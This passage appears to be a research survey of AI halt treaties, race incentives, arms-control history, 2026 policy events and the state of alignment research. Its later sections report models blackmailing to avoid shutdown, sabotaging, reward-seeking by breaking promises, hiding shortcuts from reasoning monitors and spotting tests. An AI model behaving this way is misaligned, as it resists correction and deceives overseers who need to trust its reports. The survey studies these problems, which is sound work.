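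Averages also hide sudden jumps. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Another jump of that size could come with little warning, and an entirely different kind of AI might need few chips. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body extend the restrictions to other approaches that begin to look dangerous, but its inspectors would first have to learn that those approaches exist.

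An important assumption in the draft is now out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously able to advance AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training and mostly leave people free to use finished models. AI now does some of this research, so a government could use a legal model to search for better algorithms, and stopping that would mean monitoring what people ask models to do. Scher and colleagues warned that this would require more invasive controls, and that every year of delay would make the checks harder.

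### Why each side might race anyway

Even if inspectors could enforce a treaty, it would have to be worth keeping. Suppose two powers each choose whether to hold to a halt or race to build AGI. If both hold, each gets 10. If only one races, it gets 12 and the other gets 2. If both race, each gets 5. Whenever one or both race, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0 instead. These numbers are invented to illustrate the incentives. Each cell gives the expected payoff to power A and then to power B.

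| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 10, 10 | 2(1 − p), 12(1 − p) |
| A races | 12(1 − p), 2(1 − p) | 5(1 − p), 5(1 − p) |

With no risk of catastrophe, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each power does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 when they could have had 10. This changes when p is above 1/6, or about 17 per cent, because the payoff from racing alone, 12(1 − p), is then less than the 10 from a joint halt. A power that expects its rival to hold then does best by holding too. But if it expects its rival to race, it should still race, because 5(1 − p) is more than 2(1 − p) whenever p is below 1. The two powers can therefore settle into a lasting halt or a race, depending on what each expects of the other.

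If A thinks there is a chance q that B will hold, holding is A's better choice when

q > 3(1 − p)/(1 + 9p).

Government A has to be about 86 per cent sure that government B will halt too if the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, but only 27 per cent sure if the risk is 50 per cent. The confidence each government needs depends on its own estimate of the danger, so a halt could fail because one of them thinks AGI is fairly safe, even if the other thinks it is very dangerous.

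Inspections give a government grounds for trust and make cheating less rewarding. Suppose inspectors catch a government that is secretly racing with probability d, early enough for the other side to start racing on equal terms. The cheat then gets 5 instead of 12, so cheating is worth (1 − p)(12 − 7d) on average. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should persuade governments to stop. In this example, that risk alone would not be enough, since racing while the other side holds would still be worth 10.8. But if inspectors had more than about a 13 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, holding would be the better choice. Even with no risk of catastrophe, a 29 per cent chance of detection would be enough. These low thresholds assume that inspectors catch the cheat before it gains a lead that nobody can close, and catching it later achieves much less.

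Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against a country's own interests. They trace the case for racing to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it first could dominate the world; a country's safety therefore depends on who controls it first; and some rival is already racing or soon will be. They first grant all four and argue that racing would still be a mistake because it makes several catastrophes more likely. AGI might escape human control, or a small group might use it to seize power. A rival might start a war to avoid losing the race. Rapid change might bring down one institution after another, or lead to gradual disempowerment.

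These dangers depend on different assumptions, so dismissing one gives little reason to dismiss the others. If there were five independent risks of 5 per cent each, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 23 per cent, above the one-in-six mark in the example. But they do not all threaten the winner equally. If the winner uses AGI to dominate everyone else, that is a disaster mainly for the losers, and a selfish government would not count it as a reason not to race.

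Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question two assumptions they had granted. They doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. If they are right, winning is worth less, and if racing alone were worth less than 10 in the example, a country would do best to hold when its rival holds, at any level of risk. They also deny that a rival's decision is fixed. Racing makes rivals more likely to race, while cooperation and carefully designed threats can make them less likely to. They accept that racing might be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but find that certainty implausible.

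The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He calls the contest a suicide race, because nobody knows how to control the AI it would produce and so the winner loses too. In the example, this corresponds to p close to 1. With a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, a power should hold even if it thinks there is only a 4 per cent chance that its rival will. Tegmark therefore expects governments to restrict their own companies out of self-preservation, without waiting for a treaty. This would make a halt far easier to reach, but only if governments came to share his view of the danger.

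The case for racing is most persuasive to people who do not believe their rival will stop. They can accept that AGI is very dangerous and still reason that if one country holds back, the danger remains and someone else takes the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, thinks the survival of the free world will be at stake. That year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Supporters can add that a careful country with a long lead could slow down near the end and still be ahead, and that alignment researchers learn most from the newest systems. On this view, p depends on which country leads, and racing might even reduce it.

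That argument is good if reliable inspections aren't available. If they are, governments can test its main premise, because a rival that refuses inspections gives a fairly clear sign of its intentions. The plan to slow down near the end also needs a long lead. Scher and colleagues put the American lead in 2025 at around six months, which leaves little time to solve whatever problems turn up.

### What arms control has managed

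The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 parties, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 declared facilities. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons. North Korea signed it, left and built them too. Most historians of the subject consider the treaty a success because many more countries could have built a bomb. The same record would be a failure for a ban on superintelligence if, as Scher and colleagues assume, one system could be enough to destroy humanity. The treaty also let the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them, whereas a halt would take the technology away from the two countries that lead in it.

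Leading powers have sometimes accepted limits on weapons they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, though Japan left the system in 1936. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a whole class of nuclear missiles and let each other's inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories. The United States withdrew in 2019, after 32 years, accusing Russia of cheating. A halt that lasted 32 years on average would have about a 3 per cent risk of collapse each year. One treaty is a poor basis for a forecast, but this one had inspectors, strong support at the start and no end date.

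Governments have less experience of giving up a weapon before they have it. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them much. Armies lost little by agreeing, because they had other ways to disable an enemy. Governments that believe AGI could decide the balance of power will not give it up as easily.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of an agreement that nobody can check. It came into force in 1975 without an inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders argued about the cause until after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

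To check a halt on AI, inspectors would have to monitor both large data centres and research on algorithms. Like uranium enrichment plants, large data centres are expensive, use a lot of power and depend on a few suppliers, so the nuclear record gives some reason to think that inspectors could keep track of them. Research on algorithms is more like biology, because a few people can do it in an ordinary building and much of it looks the same as permitted work. Scher and colleagues concede that a small team with ordinary hardware might escape notice. As algorithms improve and dangerous training needs fewer chips, the inspectors' task becomes more like monitoring biology research.

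### What governments and companies did in 2026

Chinese and American leaders discussed AI repeatedly in 2026. After a September summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", so the dialogue's title does not mean that the governments were discussing superintelligence in the usual sense.

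Scher and colleagues list a hotline between the US and China among the steps governments could take immediately to prepare for a treaty. It might keep an AI accident from escalating into war, and it gives officials practice in discussing awkward subjects with each other. But a hotline doesn't require either government to stop anything, and *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders ended their summit without a formal AI agreement. President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.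 Shared tests could help the inspectors of a future halt, who would need to agree on what counts as a dangerous model.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, but mentions no agreement on AI. The two accounts may differ only in emphasis, but a promise that only one side reports gives an inspector nothing to check. A rule about who may order an attack also doesn't limit how capable AI becomes. At the same gathering, Trump opposed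 global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the chip dispute as unresolved despite the leaders' warmth. The curbs show that Washington can set policy for AI hardware and apply it beyond its borders, and enforcing a halt would take some of the same skills. But Washington imposed the curbs to keep the United States ahead. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to maintain their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

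The export curbs could also make a later halt harder to check. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it may buy, because it was trying to build its own supply chain, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Scher and colleagues rely on a handful of companies making nearly all the chips. If China succeeds, inspectors will also have to watch Chinese factories, which China had good reason to keep secret while the curbs lasted.

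Within the United States, the government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Getting six competitors to agree within a few months suggests that the government has some ability to organise them, and the auditors may learn things that a treaty's inspectors would later need to know. However, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, and the commitments do not require any company to stop training.

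OpenAI has paused training twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and from 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A leading developer can evidently interrupt its most valuable work and survive, and at least one company has the switch that a government would want to control. But OpenAI stopped for days, because of a problem of its own, and could start again when it was satisfied. Stopping for years while a competitor might be catching up would be much harder.

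American competition law would be an obstacle for companies that wanted to halt AI development together. In September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

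The suit's claims are unproven, and the subscribers may well lose. But the risk of such a case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the conversations that would have to come before a voluntary halt. A halt imposed by law would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another.

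## What a complete technical solution would be

Most proposals for a halt would end it once researchers had solved alignment, so somebody would have to judge whether they had. The answer depends on which kind of alignment is meant, because a method that made one program follow one person's orders might do little to make an economy of machines serve humanity.

### From an obedient machine to a well-served society

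Suppose a supermarket chain puts an AI system in charge of its prices and purchasing and tells it to win the grocery market in a town. An obedient system will do what the managers meant, so it will not burn down a rival's warehouse. But it may well sell bread below cost until the smaller shops close, because that is what they had in mind.

A corrigible system accepts correction, retraining or shutdown by the people in charge of it. If the chain's board ordered a week's suspension for an audit just before the last rival gave up, a perfectly obedient system would comply. But if the builders had made a small mistake in the system's aims, so that it cared more about winning the market than about following orders, it would have a reason to delay the audit, because it couldn't win while switched off. Nearly any goal gives a system a similar reason to avoid being shut down. Researchers therefore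 want corrigibility to hold even when a system's other aims are wrong, so that people have a chance to fix them.

If the managers never ask the system to stop, the town ends up with one grocer and high prices, even though the system was obedient and corrigible throughout. To prevent that, the system would have to take into account more than its operator's wishes. The best-known proposal of this sort is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from 2004. Builders would tell the system to work out what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, and to act on the wishes that people would then share. These instructions would take the place of a list of values. The extrapolation is meant to correct for the moral mistakes of the day, so a system built on this principle in 1700 might have opposed slavery, even though many people then accepted it.

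A system that pursued CEV might disobey an order to drive the small shops out of business. It might also resist retraining if it was confident that the board wanted something humanity would reject. Builders may therefore have to choose between these kinds of alignment.

Even if every machine pursued CEV, together they might not serve society well. Suppose ten grocery chains each had such a system, and each system stocked up when a bad harvest was forecast so that its customers would not go hungry. Together, the systems could cause the shortage they were trying to prevent. On the other hand, a society might do well with machines that merely obey, if competition law stopped a chain from selling below cost to ruin its rivals.

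The commenter who answered Roko in 2023 assumed a complete technical solution, the most demanding form of obedience, and trusted the builders to choose something like CEV as the aim. They expected a superintelligence to be beyond human control once running, so the builders would have to get the aim right the first time. Another participant preferred a corrigible system, which allows for mistakes but has to answer to some particular group of people.

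### How much a solution has to cover

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a lower bar in the first essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He considers the problem solved if builders have created superintelligent agents and can safely use the agents' main beneficial abilities, and no "loss of control" has occurred. In a loss of control, AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. Carlsmith also describes several stricter standards, but his definition doesn't require any of them.

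| Standard | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Near-term safety | No loss of control in roughly the first few decades after superintelligence |
| Permanent safety | No loss of control ever |
| Safety at all scales | The ability to build even the most capable systems possible safely |
| Fully competitive safety | Safe methods cheap enough to keep pace with extremely reckless developers |
| Complete alignment | Systems that fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection, as in CEV |

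He sets the lower bar mainly because people with a safe superintelligence could ask it for help with everything else, including designing its successors. If it could not find a safe way to build them, human researchers would hardly have done better.

Carlsmith also doubts the usual argument for complete alignment. That argument assumes that nobody could contain or correct a superintelligence, and that it would pursue its goals so hard that a small error in its values would ruin the future. Imperfect values are much less dangerous if people can still correct the system. It might also be enough to "handle" the problem, as he calls it, by using superintelligent agents only for limited tasks, such as mathematics, or under very restrictive conditions.

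But Carlsmith admits that someone could solve alignment in his sense too late to avert a loss of control. A dangerous system might already be loose, more reckless developers might hold most of the power, or the safe method might be too slow to use in a race. For a technical solution to be enough, it would therefore have to meet a stricter definition than his. Whoever builds the first superintelligences would need to have the method, and it would have to be practical enough that they actually used it.

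### Whether there is a fixed target

Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence doubts that a complete technical solution is possible. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), he argues, among other things, that aligned systems can form harmful collectives. He also argues that even for a single system, alignment has no well-defined target, and that if someone specifies one, nobody can guarantee in general that the system will meet it.

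The target is unclear partly because people disagree, and adding up their preferences may not resolve the disagreement. Suppose Ana ranks privacy first, then security, then growth. Ben ranks security first, then growth, then privacy, and Cem ranks growth first, then privacy, then security. Two of the three prefer privacy to security, two prefer security to growth, and two prefer growth to privacy. Whichever aim the builders choose, a majority would prefer a different one. Not every group is split like this, but a system that serves what people want needs a rule for those that are, and choosing that rule is a moral decision.

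People's values also change, and AI may help change them. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". People who talk to AI systems every day might gradually accept giving them more authority, and the systems would then conform to values they had helped create.

Judging alignment by results does not avoid the difficulty. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer in 2000. It would have done what its makers wanted by the standards of the time, but if transformers later did great harm, someone judging by consequences would have to call it misaligned. He concludes that people should judge a system against a target they set beforehand.

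One reply, which Großmann credits to Gabriel and Keeling, is to align AI with principles produced by a fair process, so that nobody has to find the one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. That shift is still progress, since countries run elections and courts without first agreeing on morality.

Großmann's first claim is a serious problem for CEV, because people's wishes might not converge however long they thought, and the result might depend on whose wishes the system started from. It is a much smaller problem for obedience. The supermarket's managers know well enough what they mean by winning the market. They won't have formed an intention about every odd situation, but Carlsmith points out that it is often enough to prevent behaviour they would clearly reject after a little thought. The 2023 argument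 requires a method for installing whatever aim the builders choose. Großmann's claim makes choosing the aim harder, but it doesn't show that such a method is impossible.

### What the impossibility results prove

Großmann bases his second claim partly on theorems from computer science. He cites a 2026 paper by Ayushi Agarwal, which proves that a given alignment property is undecidable for systems able to run arbitrary programs. This means that no procedure can determine, for every such system, whether it satisfies the property on all possible inputs.

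The standard argument for results of this kind starts by supposing that someone has a checker that can correctly determine, for any program, whether it would ever launch a missile. They could then take any program that has no access to missiles and add a line at the end that launches one. The new program launches a missile if and only if the original one finishes running. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs.

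This rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program. It is still possible to prove that some programs are safe. For example, a program that prints one word and stops will never launch a missile. It is also possible to have a cautious checker that approves only the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. Builders don't need to assess every possible AI system, because they can choose to build one that passes.

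Agarwal also shows that the problem is decidable but NP-hard for feed-forward networks, in which information flows from input to output without loops. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. In a common type of network, each unit either passes its signal on or outputs zero, so n units can have up to 2^n combinations of on and off. For 300 units, that is up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and modern AI models have vastly more than 300 units.

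But NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and the cases people care about may be much easier. Engineers routinely solve very large instances of NP-hard problems when they check chip designs or schedule airline crews, because those instances have structure their programs can exploit. Developers might likewise design networks that are easy to check.

Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results, but replies that a general guarantee has to cover rare and difficult cases too. His reply is most convincing when someone is looking for the worst case, as an attacker would, or as an AI system might if it were trying to escape its monitors. He cites Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. This proves that such filters cannot protect every model, but it doesn't show that the models companies build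 are like the constructed ones.

The most direct answer is "guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes count as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification within the model, with a bound on the probability of harm. An AI could do the hard work of finding a proof, and a much simpler program could check it.

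Großmann objects that such a guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model. A good world model may be feasible for an insulin pump, but nobody has one for a whole society. Specifications have gaps too. In one of his examples, a model that must never help attackers is building a secure chat program and finds an unknown flaw in popular encryption software. It avoids the flaw with an unusual workaround that could show an observant reader where the flaw is. The specification's writer would have to decide in advance whether that counts as helping an attacker. Guaranteed safe AI therefore looks promising for systems with narrow jobs, but much less so for a superintelligence with general responsibilities.

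### Whether good enough is enough

Another response to Großmann is that people could rely on imperfectly aligned machines, as they already do on imperfect doctors and aircraft. Großmann accepts this for many uses, but argues that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times, and can spread if systems copy themselves or influence one another.

Small risks accumulate over many decisions, as they do over the years of a halt that might collapse in any year. If each of a million important decisions has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in disaster, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. If people catch and repair 999 out of every 1,000 failures before they become disasters, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. Whether an imperfect solution is safe enough therefore depends heavily on corrigibility, because people can only repair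 a failure if the system lets them. The calculation is too optimistic, since copies of the same model share flaws and may all fail together.

A more radical view is that the work of making AI safe never ends. In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, the AI researcher Stephen Casper (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology. Engineers have nearly solved what he calls the "nuclear alignment" problem, because reactors and bombs reliably do what their users want, but the danger of nuclear war remains. He expects advanced AI to spread in the same way and to need constant supervision by capable institutions.

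Commenters on the essay raised two main objections. One commenter compared alignment methods to the strictest biosafety equipment, which is worth inventing even though some laboratories study dangerous viruses without it. Casper agreed that such tools are good to have but thought the leading companies focused on alignment more than its usefulness justified. Another commenter expected systems far more capable than people to solve most coordination problems, so the difficult period would last a few decades at most. Casper thought this depended on AI becoming so powerful that ordinary institutions lost control, which he considered unlikely.

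Casper is probably right that a society full of AI systems would need supervision for as long as it kept changing. The narrower problem of making each system do what its builders intend could still be completely solved, just as reactor engineering can be nearly complete while diplomacy is not. In the comments, he went further and said that researchers were more likely than not already good enough at alignment to be safe, though experiments from 2026 give reasons to doubt that.

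### Where the research stood in 2026

The most encouraging of these experiments tried to fix a fault Anthropic had found in its own models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in tests set in fictional companies. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different material. They then measured how often each version misbehaved in three kinds of test, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. They measured the amount of training material in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

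| Extra training | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Scenarios much like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the model also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

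The advice conversations looked quite unlike the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only talked about it. But they worked as well as 28 times as much material that closely resembled the tests, and they also improved the model's behaviour on a separate, broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, since misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles Anthropic had written for it.

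A model can do well on a safety test and still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide a problem without removing it. They do not think their better methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they call the alignment of superintelligent models "still an unsolved problem".

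Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two reports are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to unlike situations, in older models and on a limited set of tests. But a complete solution would have to work every time, and Lindsey described failures that happen often.

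A model can also behave well for the wrong reason. Developers train models by having an automatic grader score the models' answers, so a model may learn to aim for high scores rather than to do what the developers want. Both aims produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The documents for the other copy said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

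A version from early in the run broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later model's honesty depended mostly on what it expected the grader to reward. The size of the trend varied between tasks, and safety training might have reduced it. But Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as companies do more training of this kind, because pleasing the grader works on almost any task.

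Punishing bad behaviour can make it harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61 per cent fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. For this reason, Google avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning. Models also increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers can learn less from reading it.

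Developers can make today's models behave well most of the time, and they can often find and fix the exceptions. But they have no method that reliably gives a chosen aim to a system more capable than they are. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

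### What evidence would show that a solution was complete

A long run of good behaviour would be useful but limited evidence of a complete solution. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A million clean tests would still be consistent with about three failures per million uses, or 300 a day for a system that people used 100 million times a day. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but a system that recognises a test may behave differently in it. When Højmark and colleagues told models what the grader preferred, some models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, treated the question as a test and chose the answer that would look good.

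Better evidence would come from changing what a system expects and finding that its behaviour stays the same. A system with the right aims should keep its promises whether it expects the grader to reward honesty or dishonesty, and whether or not it thinks anyone is watching. Researchers could also train hidden aims into some models and ask a separate team to find them. If the team found all 60 of 60, the same rule would put its chance of missing one below about 5 per cent, but only for the kinds of aim that researchers had thought to plant.

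The most convincing evidence that a technical solution is complete would be an understanding of how a system's aims arise inside it, good enough to predict what it will do in untested situations. Two leading groups have moved away from pursuing this directly. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that their team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering of models to work on more immediate problems, and Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic. Their new work may well make current systems safer, but it is less likely to produce the understanding that would justify calling a solution complete. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their own methods work, or whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable.

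Researchers also cannot safely test the most important case, giving a superintelligence a real opportunity to take power. The draft treaty from MIRI's governance team would require a years-long record of success and agreement among researchers, but most of that record would have to come from weaker systems. Without a theory of why a method should keep working, researchers could not tell from the record whether the method would fail once a system could resist its makers.

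Under Carlsmith's approach, people need to know less in advance. They could give the first superintelligences limited jobs, keep the ability to switch them off, and extend their responsibilities as evidence accumulates. They would need to establish corrigibility first, which is unusually hard to test because a system that intended to resist shutdown once it was strong enough would have good reason to accept it until then.

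## Whether solving alignment would make good governance unnecessary

If researchers found a complete technical solution to alignment but governments remained slow and divided, the outcome would depend on who built transformative AI, what they wanted, and what everyone else was doing.

### The case for leaving it to the builders

The commenter who answered Roko in 2023 thought that such a world would not need much competent governance. With some help from another participant, the argument went roughly like this:

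1. Researchers at the leading laboratory would control the first AGI, or at least decide what it was for.
2. They would aim it at something like CEV, humanity's considered wishes, or at some other goal that was nearly as good.
3. The AI would prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival.
4. It would also work out the institutions that people had failed to devise, and find the persuasion and force needed to set them up.

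If each of the four steps had a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold about 66 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent each, the figure would be 24 per cent. A step could fail without causing disaster, since a government that took the AI from its makers might also use it for decent ends. But solving alignment would be sufficient only if most of the ways the steps could fail were unlikely or harmless.

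### Who would give the orders

The commenter mostly trusted AI researchers, and thought that people clever and conscientious enough to lead research at a big laboratory tend to be good as well. The commenter also thought that once these researchers had solved the technical problem, they would need only a little goodness to choose an aim that served everyone, and would be very unlikely to make their chief executive a permanent ruler.

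Roko replied that the researchers would have very little say. Companies, regulators and politicians would all be involved, and the researchers might have no more authority over AI than physicists had over the hydrogen bomb.

The commenter thought the Manhattan Project supported the opposite view. The physicists, the generals and the labourers all wanted the atomic bomb to explode as powerfully as possible, and the physicists volunteered knowing that others would decide when to use it. The commenter added that, unlike a bomb, a superintelligence would control itself once it was running, so the decisive moment would come when the researchers set its aims. Roko answered that the physicists' kind of control would not be good enough for AI.

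The history mostly supports Roko. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing terms of surrender, but he did not receive the petition before the attack on Hiroshima. A superintelligence would differ from a bomb, as the commenter says, but if everyone knows that its aims will be permanent, employers and governments have even more reason to dictate them in advance.

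Roko also doubted that anybody controls the aims of current AI systems. Developers train the models, but users, markets, elections and company politics influence what developers train them to do. A complete technical solution would remove some of this vagueness because somebody would have to state the aim, and the right to state it would become extremely valuable.

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was a small, early example of conflict over who decides how AI is used. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to S&P Global, the Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how it used such tools in a national security emergency. In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products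 might endanger the military.

A federal judge struck down that designation in August, ruling that it violated the company's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). But the Pentagon had made a second designation under a different law, and an appeals court upheld it on 25 September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). One judge dissented (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

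The company could refuse the government's terms, but the government could penalize it for refusing. Executives, officials and judges handled the dispute, and the researchers who train the models had no formal role. A government would presumably press much harder for control of a superintelligence.

*Alignment is not enough* describes an imaginary company, Onus, that announces an AGI with a certificate showing that it will do what the company intends. Spies and criminals then try to steal the AGI, the US government looks for a national security reason to seize it, and another company may be only a few months behind. Onus could not set up a legitimate body to take charge of the AGI in that time, so the essay argues that people need to plan one beforehand.

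### Whether anyone could be trusted with it

One participant in the 2023 discussion expected the lead researcher to keep the power, and was not especially worried. Somebody has to control a corrigible AI, and this participant thought that even a randomly chosen person with near-limitless power would do far better than most people imagine. In their view, pursuing power corrupts people more than having it does. They thought an ordinary person who already had unlimited power would gradually act more on sympathy, and eventually let everyone do as they liked as long as they left others free to do the same.

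There is little evidence either way, because nobody has ever had that much power. Many absolute rulers were cruel, but they all had rivals who might overthrow them, so they never stopped struggling for power. A more serious problem is that whoever gained such power would not be chosen at random. *Alignment is not enough* points out that company leaders tend to reach the top by pursuing a narrow set of interests more effectively than other people, which is poor preparation for using power with restraint.

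Who leads the top AI companies also depends partly on luck. Amodei told an interviewer that there was "a certain randomness" in who ended up leading the fastest-growing ones, and that he was uncomfortable with power concentrating "almost overnight, almost by accident", as Fortune (2026) reported. In a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he listed AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments, and said the companies' governance deserves a lot of scrutiny. His candour is a mildly good sign about him, but someone else might be in charge when the important decisions are made.

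Even a kind person could go wrong by small steps. In the Onus essay, the AGI's owner asks it for treatments for the 100 deadliest diseases. It provides them, but health systems are slow to adopt them, so the AGI draws up a plan to change those systems that involves a few minor threats to officials. The owner then decides that inequality is a major cause of illness and goes into politics to reduce it. After an international crisis, the owner sets up new global institutions, and by then has remade much of the world without anyone's consent.

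The AGI's owner could have asked it at any point whether most people would object. The essay replies that ruling without consent is wrong even with excellent advice, and that a merely obedient AI might give vague answers to moral questions, as chatbots often do. How bad the outcome is therefore depends on how much one values democracy for its own sake. Someone who cared only about health and wealth might be quite satisfied with it.

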